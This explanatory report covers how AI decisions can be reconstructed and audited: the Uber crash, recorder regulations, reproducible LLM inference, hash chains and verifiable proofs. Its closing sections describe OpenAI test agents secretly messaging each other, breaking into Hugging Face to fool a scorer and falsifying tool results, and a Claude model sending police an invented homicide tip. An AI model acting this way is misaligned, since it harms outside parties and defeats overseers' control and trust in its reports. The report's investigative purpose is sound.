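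A slight communication delay made it impossible to tell, even from this record, whether the final slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel. The video was also a poor guide to what the operator could have seen. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found visibility much better than in the recording.

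The data would also have been hard to interpret without Uber, which supplied a playback of the sensor data and described the design rules. A list of changing labels shows that the predictions kept resetting, but readers still need to be told that a new label made the system discard the old positions. The NTSB made six new recommendations after the crash, mostly about safety plans and oversight of testing. None covered what an automated vehicle should record, and a less cooperative company could have left investigators with much less information.

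### What the labels left unexplained

The record shows that the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle, but not why. The NTSB says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. That better explains the missing goal than the wrong label, because the NTSB also describes the software as able to label people outside crosswalks as pedestrians and sometimes predict that they would cross.

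The bicycle is an obvious possible cause of the labeling error. From the side, a person pushing a bicycle has some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist, and the list of labels had no term for the combination. Darkness, distance or disagreement between the sensors could also have contributed. To find out, a tester would need the stored sensor data and the original software. They could remove the bicycle from the data and see whether the label changed to "pedestrian", although an unrealistic edit could itself cause a labeling error.

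Comparing similar cases might also help. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely came across jaywalkers. If the company had kept recordings of those trips, investigators could have looked for people with and without bicycles at similar distances and compared the labels the system gave them. Doshi-Velez and Kortz list this kind of comparison as the third question an explanation should answer. Answering it requires records of uneventful trips as well as crashes.

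The scores behind each label would have been useful too. "Vehicle" could mean that the software was nearly certain, or that "vehicle" had scored only slightly higher than "pedestrian". The NTSB's published timeline gives only the label and the predicted path. A label that switches several times in about a second suggests that the top scores were close, but it doesn't show which other labels scored nearly as high.

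### Would different software have saved her?

Uber simulated the crash using software from September 2018, six months after the crash. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software would have predicted that she was crossing the road, started braking more than four seconds before the impact, and avoided her.

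This is a counterfactual test, but it changes a lot at once. By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads, it had:

- changed how the software combined data from different sensors
- kept an object's tracking history when its label changed
- given pedestrians away from crosswalks the possible goal of crossing
- removed the one-second delay
- raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision

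The simulation therefore suggests that the new software would have handled this crash, but it doesn't show which fault in the old software was decisive. A more informative test would start with the original version and change one rule at a time, then try combinations. Running the original version unchanged would also help. If the simulation failed to reproduce the switching labels, it would not be a reliable reconstruction of that night.

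Uber also had a stake in the result, and its engineers had written the new software after studying this crash, so success in this case is weak evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The crash happened at 39 mph, and the concern about false alarms that had led Uber to introduce the delay remained largely untested at such speeds.

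Volvo ran a different simulation, with the collision-avoidance systems that Uber had switched off. Volvo used video from the forward-facing cameras to create 20 variations of the speed and angle at which Herzberg might have been crossing. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car missed her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

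Volvo's test covered a range of cases, which makes it more informative than a single run. But it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo was testing its own product. The assumption of perfect sensors is the weakest, since Uber's software had trouble identifying Herzberg.

### When the manufacturer holds the record

US law prohibits using an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident, so people who sue a manufacturer need their own way to get the data.

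*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how difficult that can be. In 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car sent Tesla a package of crash data within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla later said it could not find the data. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered evidence of it from the car's computer, and Tesla's servers had in fact received it. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The company said it would appeal.

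Uber and Tesla each held the most important data about their own cars. Uber gave its data to a federal investigator, while the plaintiffs in Florida had to show that Tesla's data existed. A recorder does little to hold a manufacturer accountable if only the manufacturer can find or read the data.

In 2017, before the crash, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots of every kind should carry a standard "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to log their sensor data and decisions. Their team later tested the idea by staging accidents and having people investigate them using the robot's data and interviews with witnesses. The interviews can reveal what people nearby believed the robot was about to do, which its log can't record.

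### The UN rules for automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 185, which sets conditions for approving automated vehicles, would require them to have a recorder. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the text in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

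The United States belongs to a separate agreement with its own version of the rules. According to the US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each country in that agreement is expected to start adopting the rules into national law, but can decline if it gives a reason in writing. Investigators of a crash like the one in Tempe may therefore still have to rely on whatever the company chose to record.

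The regulation calls the recorder a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. The British transport research company TRL compared it to an aircraft's black box in 2025 and said that its data should make it possible to reconstruct the system's behaviour before, during and after an event. Working documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describe two kinds of record:

- Time-stamped events, such as someone switching the automated system on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions the system can handle, and the system's emergency responses.
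- A continuous series of measurements around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's movements and information from its sensors.

In April 2026 the drafting group also agreed to make images mandatory, from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The June version changed the recording specifications again, so anyone designing a recorder should check the seven-second figure against the adopted text. In Tempe, that window would have covered the period from the first radar detection, 5.6 seconds before the impact, to the operator's braking, 0.7 seconds after it.

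Investigators needed the car's labels and predictions, not just images, to explain the crash. In February the group approved a definition of "detected objects", according to its documents on GlobalAutoRegs. An investigator would want to know whether the record of a detected object includes every change of label and the path the system predicted each time.

The recording rate also matters. In March 2026, the same group chose ten samples a second over two for the next version of ordinary crash recorders, which are separate devices. Manufacturers had objected to the burden, while regulators wanted more detail for reconstructing accidents. In Tempe, the predicted path changed within a tenth of a second of the label changing to "bicycle". Two samples a second would probably have missed one of those predictions and much of the switching between "vehicle" and "other".

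GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the data must be easy to retrieve through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data is in the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's own display must also show when the system was on or off, with some limits on showing the times, to protect personal data. The standard interface addresses part of the problem in the Tesla case, because an expert would not need the manufacturer's private tools to read the data. But it doesn't by itself determine who may use it, or help if the company says it can't find the file.

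### What should trigger a recording?

Manufacturers have objected to storing too much data. OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and their suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that some triggers borrowed from truck crash recorders are unreliable signs of a crash. They consider sudden deceleration, for example, too sensitive a trigger for a system that has to keep detailed data for several months. They prefer to record when the vehicle detects a collision, with an optional second trigger based on the airbag system or something new.

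The industry has a point about trucks, which sometimes have to brake hard in normal traffic. If each hard stop triggers a recording, the recorder could fill up with events that nobody will investigate. But a recorder that relied on airbags or a large change in speed could have missed the Tempe crash altogether. The airbags did not deploy when the car hit Herzberg, and the car lost only about 2 mph in the following 0.7 seconds. The industry's preferred trigger would work only if it could also detect a collision with a pedestrian, which barely slows a heavy vehicle.

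Near misses raise a similar problem. TRL included them among the events that the data should help people understand, but the UN group has left them for a later phase because members still need to agree on what counts as one and how recording them would improve safety. Records of near misses could show, before anyone is hit, that a system keeps changing how it classifies people with bicycles. They would also take up more storage and include more people who had nothing to do with a crash.

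### Cars without labels to store

Uber's system had separate stages for detecting objects, labelling them, predicting their paths and planning the car's response, so it produced readable intermediate results that could be stored. Some newer driving systems are "end-to-end": a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In an October 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that it is hard to see how such systems reach their decisions, to reproduce those decisions, and to find the root cause of an accident.

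Japan proposed that the UN group first identify the problems, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. Until the group amends them, a vehicle could record complete images and accurate speeds but no value for "bicycle" or "pedestrian". Investigators would need the exact model as well as the recorder, so that they could look for those concepts in the model's activations, as McGrath and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero's, and test whether changing them altered the braking.

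## Running a stored decision again and showing that the record is unaltered

Most tests of a past decision require running the original system again. In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017), Stoica, Song and colleagues wanted AI systems to "record and faithfully replay" the computations behind a decision, first with the original inputs and then with altered ones. If a video security system raised a false alarm, an engineer could replay the footage with parts of the picture masked until the alarm stopped, or look for similar past footage that had led to the same decision.

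The tester first replays the decision unaltered, because altered runs are hard to trust if that replay doesn't reproduce the original result. The same is true of simulations of the Tempe crash.

### What an exact replay needs

Rerunning a language model that drafts loan decisions requires much more information than rerunning the triage formula, which needs only three numbers and the right version of the points table.

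| What to keep | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights and version | A newer version may decide differently |
| Full input | It includes instructions the lender adds that the applicant never sees |
| Settings | They control, for example, how much randomness the software uses |
| Random seed | This is the starting number from which software generates its "random" choices |
| Retrieved documents | A web page or policy document may have changed since |
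| Tool results | A credit database may return something else today, and calling a tool again could repeat a payment |
| Software and hardware | Different chips or program versions can round numbers differently |

Doshi-Velez and Kortz assumed that testers could reliably repeat an AI system's computations. For a language model, a record that contains everything in the table may not be enough to do this.

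### One prompt, 1,000 times

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text each time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that the company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but in a loan decision the same kind of variation could change "approved" to "refused".

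The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 has two answers:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions. The order of those additions depends on how busy the server is:

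1. The server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together, in a batch.
2. In a large batch, each core of the chip can work out whole sums on its own. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts.
3. Splitting changes the order. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give the example of four numbers that one core adds as *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* and two cores add as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). For 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, with three digits, the results are 1,000 and 1,010.
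4. The scores of the possible next tokens therefore shift slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one may win.
5. The model reads its own output as it writes, so one different token can change everything after it.

Thinking Machines Lab found that, contrary to a common theory, chance differences in which core finishes first cause almost none of the variation in answers. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result every time. An identical batch of requests would also give identical answers, but a user can't control who else is using the service.

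The batch is therefore an input that the record leaves out. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the standard operations give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape. Many systems might only need to log batch shapes, without keeping other customers' prompts, although the tester would have to recreate the right shape for every token.

### Making the answer independent of the batch

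The alternative is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation where the order could change, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

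vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now have repeatable modes of this kind. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of up to 74% of the work a server can do with vLLM's mode. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable answer can cut the speed of its entire batch by 56%, because every request in the batch has to use the slower operations.

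Both papers propose methods that need less computation. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's repeatable mode, but it wastes a lot of computation when few people are using the server. LLM-42 lets the model generate text at full speed, rechecks the text in batches of a fixed shape, and discards any tokens that come out differently. That suits a lender that needs repeatable answers only for its formal decisions. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LLM-42 discarded 18% of one model's tokens and 45% of another's.

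The repeatable modes also don't always give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw scores digit for digit while varying how the server processed a request. On one model, three of the four repeatable configurations passed every test. On another, all four failed at least some comparisons in every category.

One of these tests compares the scores a model produced when it first wrote a text with the scores it produces when someone feeds the finished text back in. An investigator who wants to know how close the model came to choosing another word instead of "refused" would naturally take this shortcut. In one configuration, only 3 of 384 comparisons matched exactly. Most such differences are probably too small to change a word, but they could matter when two words are nearly tied.

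Qin and colleagues built their own program, Vosti, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons and which comes with a computer-checked proof that they will continue to match. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes and runs on only one chip at a time. The proof assumes the same model, software and hardware, so it doesn't apply if an investigator reruns the decision on a newer chip.

### When the developer retires the model

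A lender that rents a model over the internet can't rerun its past decisions once the developer withdraws that version. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A model the size of Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

Preserved weights help an investigator only if someone is willing to run them. An exact replay also needs the old software and the same kind of chip, which may be harder to preserve than a file. A lender that expects disputes could use a model with public weights and keep everything needed for a replay, or negotiate a contract that guarantees access to retired versions.

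### Repeated runs as a substitute

When an exact replay is impossible, a tester can run the stored inputs many times and report how often each outcome appears. The tester first has to decide what counts as the same outcome. In repeated runs of a prompt about Feynman, the most common full text appeared in 7.8% of the runs, but 99.2% of the runs gave "Queens". For a loan, it makes sense to count approvals and refusals and ignore differences in wording.

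The number of runs limits what the tester can conclude. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight occurrences in 1,000 runs point to a true rate between about 0.4% and 1.6%, and an outcome that never appears in *n* runs could still have a rate as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. These estimates assume that the runs are independent and that conditions resemble those of the original decision. Sending 1,000 requests at once to an otherwise idle server may break both assumptions.

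If a model refused an applicant and 1,000 reruns all produce refusals, the original refusal was very unlikely to be an accident of rounding or random choice. If only 600 of the reruns are refusals, the application alone didn't determine the decision, which is itself a good reason for the applicant to complain. If the record shows an approval but 998 of the reruns are refusals, someone should check the record, but the mismatch doesn't prove it false, because the original run could have produced a rare outcome.

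Counterfactual tests also become less certain. Suppose the model refuses the application in 60% of runs, and in 30% once the tester corrects the applicant's income. If both versions ran under the same 100 combinations of batch size and random seed, the original would get 60 refusals and the corrected one 30, so at least 30 of the 60 refusals would become approvals. All 60 would if the corrected version's 30 refusals occurred under conditions where the original was approved. The chance that the correction would have changed this particular refusal is therefore between 50% and 100%, and more runs can't narrow that range. An exact replay would show whether the correction changes the outcome.

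Lenders can easily reduce this uncertainty by storing the scores of the top few candidates for each token when the decision is made. If "refused" scored far above "approved", rounding at that word didn't decide the outcome.

### Three entries in a hash chain

All this assumes that nobody has altered the record. Uber and Tesla held the main evidence about their own cars, and a lender facing a lawsuit has a reason to change its files in its own favor. Replay detects only careless forgeries, because a lender with a working copy of its system can change an applicant's income, run the system again and store the new output. The false record will then replay perfectly.

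A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

A toy hash can show how this works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the applicant's credit score, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from zero. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 170 but wrongly refused the second applicant, who scored 172. The lender later changes the score in the record to 162.

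| Entry | Original score | Fingerprint | Score after the change | New fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 145 | 45 | 145 | 45 |
| 2 | 172 | 07 | 162 | 97 |
| 3 | 168 | 89 | 168 | 59 |

The third entry is the same as before, but its fingerprint has changed from 89 to 59. Anyone who wrote down 89 at the time can tell that the lender altered something. The toy hash is easy to cheat because a score of 272 would also give 07. For a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

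The fingerprints take very little storage and computing time. *NanoZK* (2026) uses SHA-256 to link the layers of a language model this way, which adds 32 bytes and about a fifth of a millisecond per layer.

A lender that keeps the whole chain to itself can still alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To prevent this, the lender has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to someone else, such as a regulator. Even then, it can rewrite anything it has added since the last handover. Privacy law may also require the lender to delete old entries, which would normally break the chain. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating but allows deletions that the keeper has to account for.

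### Proving that the lender followed its rule

A hash chain shows that a record hasn't changed, but not that the lender used the rule it claims to have used. The lender may regard the rule as a trade secret, and even if it published the rule, applicants could still wonder whether it was the one applied to them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to check the lender's claim without publishing the rule or anyone's data.

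The scheme uses cryptographic commitments. The lender calculates a short commitment and a secret opening key from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the commitment. When the lender later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the commitment, and the lender can't feasibly produce a different file that also matches.

1. Before it makes any decisions, the lender commits to its decision rule and publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
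2. For each decision, it publishes one commitment to the inputs and another to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome, and reveals nothing else about them.
4. If there is a dispute, a court can order the lender to open the commitments.

The proof can also cover a counterfactual test. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different, without disclosing how it calculates scores.

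Storing the seed makes a random draw repeatable, but officials could still try many seeds and keep one they liked. Kroll and colleagues discuss this problem in the American lottery for 50,000 residence visas a year, which some applicants suspect the government of rigging. They suggest mixing several sources into the seed, such as a number the agency committed to in advance, a number from the applicant and a number from an outside body.

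The scheme works only if the system is fully reproducible, with everything that affects the outcome stored as an input. An ordinary language-model server is not reproducible in this way because its result depends on which requests it processes together. The usual solution is to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order. The conversion also keeps proofs practical to compute. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, found that proving a model's ordinary arithmetic could take more than 1,200 times as long.

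### What the proofs cost

To prove a calculation, the software writes it as a huge set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. It then answers random challenges that a false value would almost certainly fail. One common technique checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds. Checking is therefore quick, but producing the proof is slow because the proof has to cover every step of the calculation.

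*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the available systems. The first row of the table comes from that review, and the other two come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The systems ran on different chips, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving speed | Keeps the weights secret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
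| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400 billion, with 16 billion active per token | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That cost would be trivial for a mortgage application but expensive for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day. Each proof is about 141 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

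The systems also differ in how much of a reply they prove. Sable covers the entire reply, including any random choices. By default, FlashProve certifies only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. That could be enough for a model that answers "approve" or "refuse" in a single token, but not for a letter of explanation. An optional FlashProve setting covers every token of a reply, but with a looser test.

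Both systems prove what the whole-number version of a model did. In Solberg's test on ordinary text, that version's top choice matched the original model's for 86.3% of tokens. The lender therefore has to make the decision with the whole-number version, because if it used the original and made the proof later, the proof would be about a different model. The loss of quality may be acceptable, since the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

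Checking only a sample of the calculation takes less computing power. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all of a network's activations, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. The checker recalculates each one from the activations that feed into it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method is good at catching a provider that secretly uses a very different model, especially over many requests, but it can't certify that every step of one disputed decision was correct.

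### True inputs and fair rules

A valid proof shows that a lender applied its rule correctly to the recorded inputs, but not that those inputs were true. If a clerk types an income of $4,000 instead of $40,000, the lender can still prove that it applied its rule correctly to $4,000. The applicant can find the mistake only by seeing the inputs, which is harder if the lender publishes only commitments. Applicants also need a way to check that the published commitments include their decisions, because the lender could otherwise leave some out.

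A proof also doesn't show that the rule is fair. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it good policy, but they suggest that the same tools could prove some kinds of fairness, such as passing the test with the applicant's gender reversed. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools can't guarantee that a system is free of bias, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Earnest's cohort default rate is an example. A lender could prove that it had applied the same rate-based rule to every applicant, and that reversing an applicant's recorded race would not have changed the decision, even if the rule penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often.

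## AI agents in 2026: investigating incidents from transcripts and logs

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. This loop can run for days and include thousands of small decisions, any of which people may later ask about.

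### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a lender uses one agent to check applicants' incomes and another to decide on the loans. An applicant called J. Silva states an income of $40,000. The first agent searches a payroll database for "J. Silva" and finds a different J. Silva who earns $4,000. It reports that it could not confirm the income, and the second agent refuses the loan.

| Part of the record | In this case | What an investigator can learn |
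| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | "Check each income against payroll" | Whether the agent followed the lender's orders |
| Chain of thought (reasoning text the model writes before it acts) | "Payroll shows far less than the applicant stated" | The stated reason for the next step |
| Tool calls | A search by name, with no date of birth | What the agent did |
| Results | The other J. Silva's pay | What information the agent had |
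| Messages to other agents | "Income not confirmed" | How the mistake spread |

The second agent's record on its own would show a reasonable decision based on what it had received. The cause is in the first agent's search, and the investigator needs the stored result of that search to see that the pay belonged to someone else.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for logging generative AI that set standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. Each step becomes a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to the step that triggered it, so an investigator can follow a request from one agent to the next. But in the versions published in 2025, the default was to leave out the text of instructions, inputs and outputs, because it can be long and sensitive. With that default, the log would show that the first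 agent had searched the payroll database and how long the search took, but not whose record it found.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

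In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. An estimated 30% to 40% of these tasks are impossible. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software store and began using it to communicate.

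METR received two main sets of records:

- 1.2 million entries from the message board. They made up over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries.
- About 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens long, and a million tokens is longer than *War and Peace*.

Little evidence survived from the earlier part of the incident. Agents had already been leaving each other messages in June. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the old messages. OpenAI assured METR that nothing critical to the incident had happened in the interim, but METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. Replacing a compromised system is sensible, but companies should copy the old one first.

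### Checking that the records were complete

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI traced six of the 15 with a more detailed search, then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

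Someone who had read all 285 transcripts in full would therefore have missed most of the attack, and might not have suspected that anything was missing. METR found the gap only because it could compare the transcripts with a second record, much as the investigators in Tempe compared Uber's data with Volvo's.

OpenAI then broadened its search to any transcript from the test that mentioned the message board, and found 1,196. METR sampled another 100 messages. This time it traced 93 of them to the exact action behind them, and six more only to the agent. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. That slightly overstates the evidence, since 99 out of 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95%. Some transcripts were also incomplete, partly because the system sometimes reset an agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent history. METR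 estimates that it could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

### Counting the agents and dating their actions

The 1,196 transcripts are in line with METR's figure of roughly 1,200 agents that used the board.

To count the attackers, METR had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read every transcript in sections, list the entries that showed a particular behaviour, explain each one and rate its importance from one to five. METR ran twelve such searches, and the one for attacks on Hugging Face identified roughly 700 agents. That figure includes agents that made clear preparations, such as looking online for leaked Hugging Face credentials, so it doesn't mean that 700 agents got into the company's systems.

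The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which makes it hard to tell which agent did something first. METR looked for places where an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated times for the entries in between by spacing them evenly. If entry 200 shows 14:00 and entry 240 shows 14:10, entry 220 gets 14:05.

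METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was nine hours off. Many of the known times existed only because the agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, so a better-contained incident might have been harder to reconstruct. Storing a time with every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

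### Why did the agents do it?

METR concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

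The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. An investigator who saw only their actions would have struggled to explain why they kept going after they had the codes, because the false belief that explains it was in their reasoning and messages.

METR had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

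| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

That is nearly four motives per agent, so the table shows which motives the agents mentioned but not which ones led them to act. The model also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

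A counterfactual test would be stronger evidence than the agents' stated reasons. A tester could take the transcript of an agent that was about to join, add a note that no scorer would read transcripts, and run the model from that point many times to see how often it still joined. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The caution is understandable after a break-in, but it meant METR couldn't test the stated reasons on the main model.

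### What METR could not settle

METR relied heavily on AI agents for its analysis. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the three investigators could check only a fraction of that text, but they did find mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

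The choice of model makes this worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR often found it too ready to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed. A second model from another company would have been a useful check.

The records may also contain falsehoods. Agents had falsified some tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts, and although METR found only small and obvious tests, it can't rule out subtler cases. A hash chain would not help, because it protects an entry only after it is stored.

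OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions and a period ending on 13 July, although OpenAI says the agents compromised more of its own systems after that. METR did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, which were outside the agreed scope. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, within the period it investigated.

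OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that the report mentions every important removal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, and that OpenAI should allow the kind of access the NTSB gets. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved insufficient. OpenAI was unusually forthcoming, but the investigation still depended on its voluntary cooperation.

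### A false tip to the police

In the second case, at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, used a website form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It was taking part in an automated test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

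Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, but the web page contained no description. An investigator needs both the message and the page as the model saw it to notice this, because the message looks plausible by itself.

The instructions explain part of what happened. They barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model may have treated the tip form like any other, or it may have recognised the risk and submitted it anyway. Its chain of thought, if it wrote one, might show which. A tester could also rerun the task with a ban on submitting forms, but would need to use a stored copy of the page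 to avoid the risk of sending the police another false tip.

Anthropic had a record of the tip from the start but did not notice it until 28 September, 72 days later, when it found the tip in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It disclosed the tip publicly on 9 October. The police did not know about the tip either, because their system had marked it as spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had reached a detective, Anthropic's unread record would not have stopped the detective from following it up.

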